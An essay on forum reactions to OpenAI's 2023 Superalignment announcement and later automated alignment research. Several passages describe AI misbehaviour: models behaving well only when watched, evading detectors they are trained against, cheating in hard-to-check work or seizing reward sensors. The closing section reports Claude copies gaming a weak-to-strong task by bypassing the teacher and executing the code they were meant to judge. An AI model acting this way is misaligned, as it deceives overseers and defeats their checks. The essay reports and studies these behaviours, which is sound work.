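# Hacker News on OpenAI's Superalignment announcement of July 2023

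## What did OpenAI announce, and how did it reach Hacker News?

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new research team in a post of some 900 words, *Introducing Superalignment*. The Superalignment team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The same day, a user called tim_sw submitted the post to Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site run by the startup investor Y Combinator and read mostly by programmers and founders. Readers there and on neighbouring forums, then and later, doubted that superintelligence was near, that an AI could do the safety research, and that OpenAI meant its promise. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

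### The announcement

In the post, OpenAI used "alignment" to mean making an AI system follow human intent. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI set it well above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AISN #14*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described AGI as a system that does well at a wide range of mental tasks, much as one person can learn to drive and to do many other things. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already ranked superintelligence above AGI in May 2023, when they wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* of systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

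OpenAI explained in a footnote that it focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop, and so chose the harder problem. The distinction matters because many commenters argued about AGI instead. Thinking AGI impossible rules out superintelligence too, but a person can expect AGI soon without accepting that superintelligence will follow. OpenAI said that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive "this decade", and that it might help solve many of the world's most important problems but might also lead to human extinction. It admitted that it had no way of steering such a system or of stopping it from "going rogue".

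The case for a new team rested on a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies were using to align their models. People rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they approved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), described the rating as a thumbs up or thumbs down and granted that the method worked pretty well for the models of the day. But it depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If a program is too long and subtle for the rater to check, and the rater misses a security hole, the program gets the same thumbs up as a sound one, and training then rewards the model for code that only looks correct.

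Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to the announcement, later argued that early versions of the problem had already arrived. *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), reports that AI companies had to pay expert software engineers to rate ChatGPT's code. Pay for such work had risen from a few dollars for crowdworkers to around $100 an hour for people handling GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those prices show that cheap raters no longer sufficed, but not that expert raters fail too. Aschenbrenner forecast that failure for the near future, and the whole case for a successor method depends on it.

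OpenAI added, again in a footnote, that assumptions other than the rater's competence might fail. Good behaviour in training might not carry over to real use. A model might also notice that it was being supervised and undermine the supervision, for instance by behaving well only while someone was checking. Better raters would not fix either problem, because a model could behave well in front of fully competent raters and still behave badly elsewhere.

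OpenAI planned to get past the limits of human judgement by building a roughly human-level AI researcher to do much of the alignment work. The effort was to be led by Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Sutskever had made the problem his "core research focus". Before joining OpenAI in early 2021, Leike had spent four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He worked there on learning from human feedback, which he and Sutskever now said would not scale, and on recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. The rest of the team came from OpenAI's existing alignment group and from elsewhere in the company. OpenAI also used the post to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, because it considered superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem".

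OpenAI's announcement worded the four-year goal in two ways. In the summary under the headline, OpenAI promised to solve "this problem", the steering and control of much smarter systems, within four years. Further down, the goal was only to solve "the core technical challenges", which OpenAI called incredibly ambitious and not guaranteed to succeed. Three weeks later, in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike used the broader version and said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027.

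In footnote C of the announcement, OpenAI said it would consider the problem solved only once it had also convinced machine learning and AI safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that its solution worked. If it could not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would at least let everyone plan accordingly. Under this standard, OpenAI could not declare success by itself, as it could have with a benchmark score, but it did not specify who would judge the solution or what threshold would apply. Experts could also accept a solution that fails or reject one that works, and they would be judging methods meant for systems that nobody had yet built.

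The new team would work on the machine learning problem, while other OpenAI staff would continue working on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption and overreliance. OpenAI would consult outside experts on what it called related sociotechnical problems. It said that it would share the results broadly and that helping to make other companies' models safe was part of the work.

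### Hacker News and Y Combinator

Hacker News is a plain page of links, each with a discussion underneath. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, started it in 2007. Anyone with an account can submit a link, and other readers can upvote it, which raises its score in points. The front page ranks stories by points but heavily discounts older ones, so even a popular story usually sinks within a day or so. Readers cannot downvote a story, but established users can flag it, and the site's software and paid moderators also push stories down, for example when a discussion grows heated.

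Votes also determine the order of comments. Established users can vote comments down as well as up, and other readers see the resulting order but not the scores. The top comment in a thread is therefore one that voters liked, often one posted early enough to collect votes, and it may not be typical of the comments below it. Most people write under pseudonyms, so readers usually can't tell whether someone who writes with authority about training large models does it for a living or has only recently read about it.

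Hacker News is connected to OpenAI through Altman. Y Combinator, which runs the site, funded his first company, Loopt, in 2005, and he was Y Combinator's president from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, with Y Combinator's research arm among the first donors, and later left Y Combinator to run OpenAI. By July 2023 long-standing Hacker News readers had been watching him for well over a decade, and many had applied to Y Combinator. They had more information than most people for judging whether to trust OpenAI, but also more old loyalties and grudges that could affect their judgment. Favouritism is a reasonable concern on a company forum, but the moderators' stated rule is to intervene less than usual when a story reflects badly on Y Combinator or a company it has funded.

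### The July thread

An automated feed that copies new Hacker News stories recorded the submission on 5 July, when it had 87 points and 84 comments. The feed entry includes the title, the submitter and those two counts, but not the comments themselves. Evidence of what people thought of the announcement therefore comes from later Hacker News threads and from July 2023 discussions on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, and Tildes, a small general discussion site.

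These counts are early, and the thread will have grown after the feed copied it. Hacker News Weekly's *Weekly Hacker News for the 7 days ending 2023-07-08* (2023) lists the week's 20 highest-rated stories, and the Superalignment post is not among them. The list does include "GPT-4 API General Availability" and "Threads, an Instagram app", about Meta's new rival to Twitter. Stories on the list generally had around 500 points or more by the time a second feed recorded them.

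The user beren linked to the announcement on LessWrong on the evening of 5 July. An index of that week's posts, which appears under *Towards Non-Panopticon AI Alignment*, lists the link with 175 points and 69 comments. The subject came up again on Hacker News in December 2023, when the user vagabund submitted *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the Superalignment team's study of training a stronger model with a weaker one.

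| Discussion | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment announcement, Hacker News (early count) | 87 | 84 |
| "GPT-4 API General Availability", Hacker News | 630 | 400 |
| "Threads, an Instagram app", Hacker News | 566 | 618 |
| Superalignment announcement, LessWrong | 175 | 69 |
| "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", Hacker News, December 2023 | 149 | 201 |

In the same week, a story about OpenAI's wider access to GPT-4, which programmers could use that afternoon, drew about seven times as many points as the Superalignment thread and nearly five times as many comments. Part of that gap comes from recording the Superalignment figures early. The Superalignment thread also had almost one comment per point, compared with about two for every three points on the GPT-4 story. On Hacker News, a ratio as high as the Superalignment thread's often goes with an argument, though it can equally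 mean that a few people wrote a lot. LessWrong's points don't convert into Hacker News points because LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of established members. The comment counts are roughly comparable, and LessWrong, a far smaller forum, came close to the early Hacker News count.

These threads are good evidence of which objections people raised and how others answered them, but not of how common those objections were among programmers. Commenters had to notice the story, open it and care enough to write, and people who find superintelligence absurd or terrifying are more likely to do that than people who are indifferent. Eighty-four comments may also come from far fewer than 84 people.

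The recorded reactions to the announcement's tone were warmer than the later history might suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a close reading for his AI newsletter, called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". He liked the focus on the problem and especially OpenAI's stated willingness to change its approach as it learned, but he was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan itself. On LessWrong, people raised few objections to the framing and went straight to the details. One reader of the *Introducing Superalignment* link post took the premise for granted and asked whether the team would also guard against s-risks, futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale.

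In the Tildes thread *Introducing Superalignment*, one commenter questioned the four-year goal, arguing that nobody really knew how to align a superintelligence, what success would look like, or how to test for it without a superintelligent system. OpenAI's footnote C comes closest to answering this, but the experts OpenAI hoped to convince would have no superintelligent system to test either. I think the objection is too easily dismissed as pedantry about a press release, because a deadline means little without a way to test whether it has been met.

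In another Tildes comment, someone imagined telling a superintelligence to compress 10,000 years of research by 10,000 geniuses into a month and design a cheap fusion reactor, and added that such a machine would have to be treated like a weapon of mass destruction. The machine in this example does exactly what its user wants, so aligning a system with human intent still leaves open whose intent it follows. OpenAI had put most of that question outside the new team's remit.

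In a later Hacker News discussion, the user hollerith gave an account of where the word "superalignment" came from. The user recalled that the first people to speak of AI alignment, some 10 to 13 years earlier, mainly wanted to prevent human extinction or something as terrible once AI had surpassed human abilities. The term had since taken on newer and milder meanings, and according to hollerith, OpenAI adopted "superalignment" to distinguish the original one. OpenAI's announcement didn't include this history and explained only why the company was aiming above AGI. But the account fits how OpenAI divided the work between fixing ChatGPT's everyday faults and controlling much smarter systems.

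## Did commenters think superintelligence was near?

### How soon was "this decade"?

The "this decade" in OpenAI's announcement ordinarily means by the end of 2029, about six and a half years later. On the day of the post, Semafor's *What experts make of OpenAI’s efforts to tackle ‘superintelligence’* gave the prediction as AI becoming smarter than humans "within the next decade", which adds three and a half years. OpenAI's own time frame also varied. Six weeks before the announcement, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and in December 2023 the company again wrote "within the next ten years". The Hacker News user alach11 noticed the change between July and December and wondered whether OpenAI's thinking had shifted. Loose wording is a likelier explanation,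 since OpenAI used the longer figure both before and after the shorter one.

OpenAI attached no probability to any of these dates, and "could arrive" is consistent with either a 5% or a 60% chance. Someone who expects superintelligence around 2060 can still agree that 2029 is possible, and disagrees with OpenAI only if they think the chance is too small to plan for. Commenters seldom made clear whether they thought the chance was that small or just that a later date was more likely.

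Some readers distrusted how suddenly the subject had come up. The Algorithmic Bridge's critique *Superintelligence* (May 2023) counted two uses of the word on OpenAI's blog in eight years, both in 2023. It also noted that Altman had gone in three months from treating superintelligence as a long-term matter to urging people to start thinking about it. A change of vocabulary is weak evidence about the technology either way. Altman kept using the word. In a later post, quoted in Jabberwocking's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near*, he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to turn its aim to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", and admitted that this sounded like science fiction.

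Commenters who gave their own timelines disagreed widely. In the December 2023 discussion that vagabund started on Hacker News, kromem guessed that models were one or two generations away from improving greatly by talking to themselves. AndrewKemendo thought that records of millions of people already held enough signal to capture how most people behave, but that data covering every unusual case might take a few hundred years. OpenAI's belief that AGI was only a decade away was, to wg0, one of its "very bold claims". A commenter in the Tildes thread on OpenAI's post had said that people can learn from just a few examples, an ability that AI, as far as the commenter knew, sorely lacked.

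### Can a machine learn to think from text?

The longest exchange in the December thread began with wavemode, who did not believe that language models would ever become AGI. A language model learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, which wavemode saw as only the output of human thinking. In wavemode's analogies, nobody can forecast the weather from a record of which days were rainy without knowing about air currents and warm fronts, or predict share prices from yesterday's highs and lows without knowing about earnings and the news. Wavemode guessed that the inputs of human thought are some part of what people see and hear from birth, with feelings such as joy and embarrassment serving as the reward. Wavemode expected that a model without these inputs would make fewer noticeable mistakes over time but would always be "playing catch-up".

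og_kalu answered with a counterexample from biology: researchers had trained a model on protein sequences alone, and it could produce new ones. bzbz objected that the order of amino acids already determines the protein, so this data left nothing out, while a rain diary leaves out nearly everything. But electrostatic and hydrophobic interactions also shape a protein, og_kalu replied, and nobody had supplied those to the model. The example does defeat wavemode's general rule, because a model can pick up regularities whose causes it never observes. It can do so only where the causes leave traces in the data, however, and a rain diary holds few traces of a warm front. The weather comparison therefore assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a library of human writing is more like a rain diary or more like a protein database.

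seanhunter made a similar point in mathematical terms. If thinking is a function that turns inputs into text, a learner might work out the inverse function from the text and then invert that to recover the original. This works for some functions and fails for others. From the number 9 alone, nobody can tell whether someone squared 3 or −3, and many different trains of thought can end in the same sentence. More text narrows the possibilities without guaranteeing that only one remains, and seanhunter claimed no more than that the method was doable for some problems.

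seanhunter's other example went wrong. Traders can predict prices from prices, the user argued, because under the weak form of the efficient markets hypothesis a share price already reflects all the outside information available. The weak form actually holds that today's price reflects past prices, which implies that studying past prices gives a trader no advantage. On the stock market wavemode had the better of it, and told another user that slightly beating chance might make a trader rich but was far too little for AGI.

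Two other replies questioned whether text is only an output. ithkuil pointed out that people often write in response to something they have read, so one person's output is another's input. In an online argument, both the provocation and the reply end up in the training data. evrydayhustling added that events in nature aren't inherently inputs or outputs. An air current is an effect of yesterday's pressure and a cause of tomorrow's rain. The distinction matters less than how much of a process people have recorded. They have recorded a lot of their reasoning in proofs, court judgments and bug reports, but much less of how it feels to catch a ball.

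panarky turned to children, who learn to speak by imitating the speech around them, without anyone giving them the rules of grammar, and who then use language to reason abstractly. wavemode replied that children hear words while looking at the things the words describe, and that they get feedback: some sentences get them what they want and others don't. Jensson thought that children also needed adults to correct them, which og_kalu denied, since in many cultures adults speak little to small children and the children turn out fine. The most entertaining witness was ordu, who had learned English mostly from books, often without a dictionary, and claimed to be "like an English LLM myself". But ordu came to those books already knowing Russian and what a kettle is, so the case shows that text can teach a second language to someone who has a world to attach it to.

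wavemode's reply about children has a cost for the original position. If the missing ingredients are sight, space and feedback, engineers can try to add them. sdenton4 noted that researchers already trained AI systems inside video games and expected AGI "soon" if nothing else stood in the way. An argument against learning from text alone had become a list of things to build.

orbital-decay went after the conclusion. OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do, so the system need not resemble a person. Jensson joked that by this standard farm machinery had achieved AGI long ago, since it outperforms people at 90% of the jobs of 1700, and edanm answered that a combine harvester is hardly "highly autonomous". The objection holds against wavemode's claim that text could never yield something *equivalent* to human intelligence, because a machine could lack that and still do most jobs better.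 wavemode could fall back on reliability: employers expect to train a worker and have the worker then do the job correctly, which a model with a shallow grasp of the world might not manage. That is a claim about performance, which people can test.

lossolo offered evidence of that kind, citing a DeepMind paper from the month before as a sign that language models "can't extrapolate beyond the patterns in their training data". The sentence that lossolo quoted is more cautious. In it, DeepMind's researchers concluded that the ability of such models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt "may be more closely tied" to what the training data covered than to any general talent. They had also trained their models on pairs of numbers from mathematical functions, not on language. The finding gave a reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar tasks, but it could not establish what much larger language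 models would never do.

bayindirh stated a limit that would hold for any AI: no creation can exceed the sophistication of its maker, so an AI can only fill gaps inside the collective knowledge of humanity. ctoth replied with Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for switching squares on and off generate patterns of unlimited complexity, and johncolanduoni asked how, on this theory, humans had ever arisen. Evolution has no sophistication to speak of and it produced mathematicians, so the supposed law fails.

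### From a ceiling to a timetable

diob felt that current methods had "a ceiling" and could not see how they would become AGI. Comments like this one often carried two further thoughts along with them, that superintelligence must be far off and that work on aligning it could wait. Each needs its own argument.

Even if language models have a ceiling, superintelligence could be near if another kind of system might reach it soon. In the same thread, esafak warned against ruling that out, writing that the issue was not language models "per se" and that systems learning continuously from several senses would raise the same problems. wavemode's argument does not address whether a replacement for language models is decades away.

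Commenters who called superintelligence distant rarely estimated how long alignment work would take, though whether it can wait depends on that too. If superintelligence were expected in 2050, work that takes four years, as OpenAI hoped, could start in 2046, but work that takes thirty should already have started in 2020. On OpenAI's own figures, finishing by July 2027 would leave two and a half years before the end of the decade, which is little time to try another approach if the first fails.

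*Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) argues for starting early, while granting that many people regard superintelligence as purely hypothetical. *Situational Awareness* argues more practically that researchers must place their basic bets a couple of years before the systems that will need them. Both arguments assume that the problem will not go away by itself. If companies would solve it anyway while making products that work, waiting would do little harm. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) rejects that hope in its first point, "AI safety will not be solved on its own."

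There are better reasons to delay the work than a belief that superintelligence is far off. JZL003 compared OpenAI to self-driving car companies that would rather discuss whom a car should choose to hit than why it gets confused by traffic cones. refulgentis could not recall the companies doing this, but the complaint about priorities doesn't depend on the example, since researchers who study future systems are not fixing present ones. Another reason is that if language models cannot reach superintelligence, it will come from some other design, and experiments on GPT-4 may teach little about it. That limit is a reason to think the work premature only if the new design differs in ways that matter for control, and esafak expected that it would not.

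### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

For a while events favoured the doubters. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reported that the model had found existing answers online. It had returned what people already knew, as lossolo had described. Topfi submitted a story about the episode to Hacker News, *OpenAI researcher announced GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, which drew 430 points.

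Seven months later an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that really was both Erdős's and open. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*, so that if it is written as a power of *n*, the exponent approaches 1 as *n* increases. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model constructed arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that this amount can be 0.014. In May 2026 tedsanders opened a Hacker News discussion titled *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, which had 834 points and 617 comments within nine hours.

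The disproof refutes lossolo's claim in its plain sense, because nobody had the answer and so it was not in the training data. For decades mathematicians had widely believed that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, and a system that only repeated their views would have repeated that one. The disproof also refutes bayindirh's claimed limit, if the collective knowledge of humanity means what people know.

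A narrower version of the doubt is still possible if one calls the Erdős proof recombination and reserves "extrapolation" for inventing a whole new theory. In tedsanders's thread, trostaft, a postdoctoral researcher in mathematics, found the proof fairly close to earlier work but its changes substantial. cpard attributed the success to knowing every field and moving ideas freely between them, in this case from algebraic number theory to geometry. isotypic repeated mathematicians' point in OpenAI's article that the disproof had not needed any grand new theory. But most human mathematics would also fail a test that requires a whole new theory, and a doubter who adopts that test should say in advance what would pass.

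wavemode may also have been right about the recipe and wrong about the ceiling. AI companies no longer rely on text alone. They also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so that a model tries something, learns whether it worked and adjusts. That resembles the feedback wavemode thought children had and language models lacked. The Erdős disproof therefore says little about what imitation of human writing could have achieved by itself.

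The gains in mathematics do not establish superintelligence either. In December 2023, logicchains argued that an AI should not be called much more intelligent than humans if people can still do some class of intellectual task that it cannot. That is a demanding standard, and unlikelymordant replied that Deep Blue beat everyone at chess without thinking as a person does. Still, mathematics suits these systems unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof and a failed attempt uses only computing time. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a diplomat may never learn whether another approach would have worked. It is not yet clear how far the gains in mathematics will extend to such work.

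Some doubt remained on Hacker News in May 2026. BobbyTables2 had "great trouble" seeing how "a pile of matrices" could ever innovate, but allowed that enough scale might make it possible. kaashif asked what was so special about the brain that no program could match it. Many others in the thread took the ability to innovate for granted and argued about what would be left for mathematicians to do.

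Of the commenters' views, the belief that alignment work was premature now looks the weakest. As of December 2026, three years remain in the decade in which OpenAI said superintelligence could arrive, and OpenAI estimated that the alignment work would take four. If superintelligence does arrive this decade and the work does take that long, a team starting today would finish too late.

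## Did commenters think AI could do the alignment research?

Many people who doubted OpenAI's plan thought it was circular, because OpenAI would have to trust an AI with alignment research before anyone knew how to make an AI trustworthy. Critics made this objection on Twitter, in newsletters and on LessWrong in July 2023, and Jan Leike answered several of them at length. Since then, the Superalignment team and Anthropic, a rival AI company, have run experiments relevant to the dispute.

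### OpenAI's plan, step by step

The first step in OpenAI's plan was to build the human-level AI researcher. Leike told Filan that he expected it to take over one type of task after another while people concentrated on the rest, rather than replace the team's staff one at a time. Once AI did 99% of the work, the same staff could produce about 100 times as much research, and at 99.9% about 1,000 times as much. That holds only if the remaining human work doesn't grow, but checking 100 times as many results could easily add to it.

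Leike expected the industry to automate ordinary machine learning work, such as coding and running experiments, without the team's help. The team's job was to automate the vaguer decisions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve human oversight of AI.

People need a way to grade such a researcher's work in order to train it. OpenAI proposed scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they cannot judge well alone. If the researcher writes a long program, for example, an assistant model can point to a suspicious line, so the human rater only has to check that line. Raters would be unable to judge some work even with help, so OpenAI also wanted to understand generalization, meaning whether a model that has learned to behave well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't.

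OpenAI would then check the trained model, using automated searches to look for situations in which it behaved badly and automated interpretability to look for problems in its internal workings that its behaviour did not reveal. Because a clean result might only mean that the checks were poor, OpenAI also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the checks caught them.

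If this worked, OpenAI would use vast amounts of compute to run the automated researcher and align stronger systems step by step. Leike expected the researcher to start by working out how to align "the next iteration of itself" rather than superintelligence. That more capable version would then continue the work. He thought the eventual method for aligning superintelligence would be quite different from current ones and hoped it might include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification.

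### The circularity objection

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Reuters that the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to solve safety problems. "You have to solve alignment before you build human-level intelligence," he said. The entrepreneur Emmett Shear joked that OpenAI's solution to the danger of more capable AI was to build more capable AI faster. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these and other reactions in his newsletter.

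Zvi's objection is stronger than Leahy's because it applies even if the first system is fairly well aligned. If system A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, he argued, each system probably passes on its flaws, and the process is "at best a large game of telephone". Each system is also less capable than the one it aligns, so it is poorly equipped to notice mistakes. As a made-up example, if each handover preserved 95% of what people intended, only about 60% would survive ten handovers, though alignment isn't really a percentage.

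Leike replied in a long comment under the newsletter that the plan was "not a circular strategy." He compared it to building the first compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine code. Programmers write only a minimal compiler in machine code, then use it to compile a better one, which they can write mostly in the new language.

The comparison with compilers addresses circularity in the strict sense, because the first automated researcher needs only enough alignment to do honest research, which is easier than aligning superintelligence. When Leike made much the same argument on Twitter, Leahy called it "a sensible point" but asked how OpenAI would keep the system at human level. Compilers can also pass a hidden flaw from one version to the next, however. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds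 a back door to each new version of itself, even though the source code is clean.

Leike's better answer was that if people align system B, and B thinks of a better training method, people can use that method to align system C themselves, with B contributing only the idea. He gave the example of a model that suggests how to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Engineers could rerun the training with the improvement and get a better aligned model. This breaks the chain that Zvi described, provided that people can tell a good idea from a bad one. Leike himself warned that "bad faith alignment research" was one way for an AI to gain undue power.

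He also asked why an AI as smart as the smartest humans could not solve the hard problem if those humans could. If those humans couldn't, he added, no plan that relied on humans would work either. This is a fair point about competence, but an AI that could solve the problem might still submit something other than a solution.

Zvi doubted that OpenAI could hit the "rather narrow window" of human-level ability without building something useless or something dangerous. Leike answered that language models were moving through the human range fairly slowly and put GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read undergraduate. In his interview with Filan, he proposed measuring the skills that would make a model dangerous, such as telling coherent lies or copying itself out of the company's computers, and comparing them with how much the model helped with research. Both answers depend on a model becoming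 useful before it becomes dangerous, and Leike called the order in which skills appear an empirical question.

Another worry was that an AI able to do alignment research could also make AI more capable. Leike thought companies would automate capabilities research anyway, and that alignment would benefit more from automation because far fewer people worked on it. If each field gained the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, for example, a field of 100 people would grow elevenfold, while a field of 10,000 would grow by a tenth. Alignment could still take longer, however, if it had much more left to do.

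Filan asked what would be left for the automated researcher to solve, since it would have to be smart, creative and expert in misalignment, and people would already have had to align it. Leike replied that it could be very useful without long-term goals of its own. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results. Filan saw a tension between this and automating 99.9% of the work, because choosing the next experiment requires understanding the whole project. Leike's solution, which also depends on people recognising good research, was to put the broader aims into the prompt and have people rate each suggestion when the model made it, without waiting years to see whether it worked out.

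### Is it easier to judge research than to do it?

Leike argued that checking work is easier than producing it in an earlier essay, which Zvi went through point by point. Many mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. People who could never build a phone can tell whether one works. Reviewers also spend far less time on a paper than it took to write.

Zvi objected that much of an author's time goes on write-ups, paperwork and other chores that have little to do with finding the idea. Painting a house takes 20 hours and judging the colour takes 20 seconds, he wrote, but hardly any of those 20 hours go into choosing the colour. He was also unimpressed that, according to Leike's essay, reviewers agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. If every paper has a right verdict, one reviewer must be wrong whenever two disagree, so at least 11.5% of the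 verdicts were wrong.

His most serious point was that even if people can easily check 99% of an AI's work, a deceptive AI would cheat in the other 1%. The average difficulty of checking therefore matters much less than it would with an honest but careless assistant.

Zvi had also said that judging a chess position takes much the same skill as playing well. Leike agreed that it can be very hard to tell who is winning, but said that anyone who knows the rules can tell who has won. Some alignment research has a similarly clear result. Leike's essay gave the example of an AI that proves theorems, whose proofs an ordinary program can check. Zvi accepted that such a system would be safe and useful, but asked why OpenAI was then describing a human-level researcher. A method of controlling superintelligence may not have a clear result until someone switches the superintelligence on.

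The two also disagreed about whether the planned checks would keep working. Zvi warned that training a model against detection tools teaches it to evade them. Leike replied that this depends on how much information from the tools reaches the training process. If the interpretability team sees one model a week and reports only pass or fail, at most one bit of information leaks each week. If developers instead consulted the team every day and kept the settings it liked, much more would leak. Leike's answer is practical, but it relies on a company resisting the temptation to test more often when a release is due.

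Leike accepted a limit to AI-assisted judging in a LessWrong exchange that Zvi reprinted. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, asked about obfuscated arguments, in which an AI builds a long argument containing an error that the judge cannot find, even with another AI's help. Leike said there had never been good reason to expect methods such as AI debate to scale indefinitely, but he did not think the problem would block alignment research any time soon. Paul Christiano, who had developed some of these methods, saw little sign of a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. He worried more about how people would judge. If they reward good outcomes, an AI may learn to seize the sensors that report them, and if they judge plans before they are carried out, they may reject good ones because the AI knows things they don't.

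Readers of the LessWrong copy of Zvi's critique argued both sides. The user orthonormal thought it unwise to train a powerful AI to think about deception and people's mental blind spots, as an alignment researcher must. Another commenter answered the telephone argument by saying that a misaligned model would lie only about specific things that people found hard to verify. A human-level model would also have trouble coordinating its lies across many copies. That makes it plausible to get useful work from an imperfect system, but most of the important claims in alignment are hard to verify.

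The recorded exchange between Leike and Zvi ends with Leike's long comment. Leike had expected useful evidence soon on whether AI could detect problems that people had planted in a model, but the team's first well-known experiment did not test this.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Zvi had written that if he were to pursue such a plan, he would first try to get a less capable system to align a more capable one. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues on the Superalignment team published a similar experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had no superhuman model for people to supervise, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

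They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

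If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, or 50%. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would recover 0%.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The students usually outperformed their teachers. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language questions once the researchers added a training term that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. Students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap on chess, and ordinary training typically recovered only about 10% on human preferences. The preference result is poor for OpenAI's purposes, because predicting human preferences is central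 to the training method the company needed to replace.

The experiment shows that the game of telephone doesn't always lose information. A strong model may already know how to do a task, and a flawed teacher can bring out that knowledge without passing on all of its errors. But Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors, because they will have learned from so much human writing. Their models had also probably seen people doing similar tasks in their training text, but that text wouldn't show people using superhuman abilities. The experiment also didn't include a student with a reason to deceive its teacher.

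In the Hacker News thread that vagabund started about the paper, Jensson wrote that having people rate every output of a language model would take "the whole worlds workforce for many years". Companies can avoid this by training a second model on a sample of human ratings and having it rate the rest. The labor required is therefore a weaker objection to human oversight than the raters' mistakes, which the second model also learns.

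### AI systems doing alignment research in 2026

Leike moved to Anthropic after OpenAI dissolved the team, and in April 2026 he and his colleagues there had AI models work on the weak-to-strong problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. The copies of Claude then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

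The researchers then tried Claude's best method on tasks Claude had not worked on. It recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another of Claude's methods recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. All these tests used small models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also describes a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers had tried only one method, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, and they suspected that the signal they had drawn from the larger model was too weak.

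The copies of Claude also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, one ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the answers. Anthropic was able to catch and disqualify these entries because people could still understand what Claude had done, but it warned that later models might produce an "alien science" that people could not check.

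Anthropic's second experiment came closer to the work OpenAI had imagined. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a small model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. They also worked on a benchmark Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

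Anthropic compared Claude with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average human proposal closed 20%. Anthropic also reported that Claude's best proposals performed 20% better than the best human ones, a much narrower difference. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, so the result is better evidence of the value of quick, easy trial and error than of who has the better ideas.

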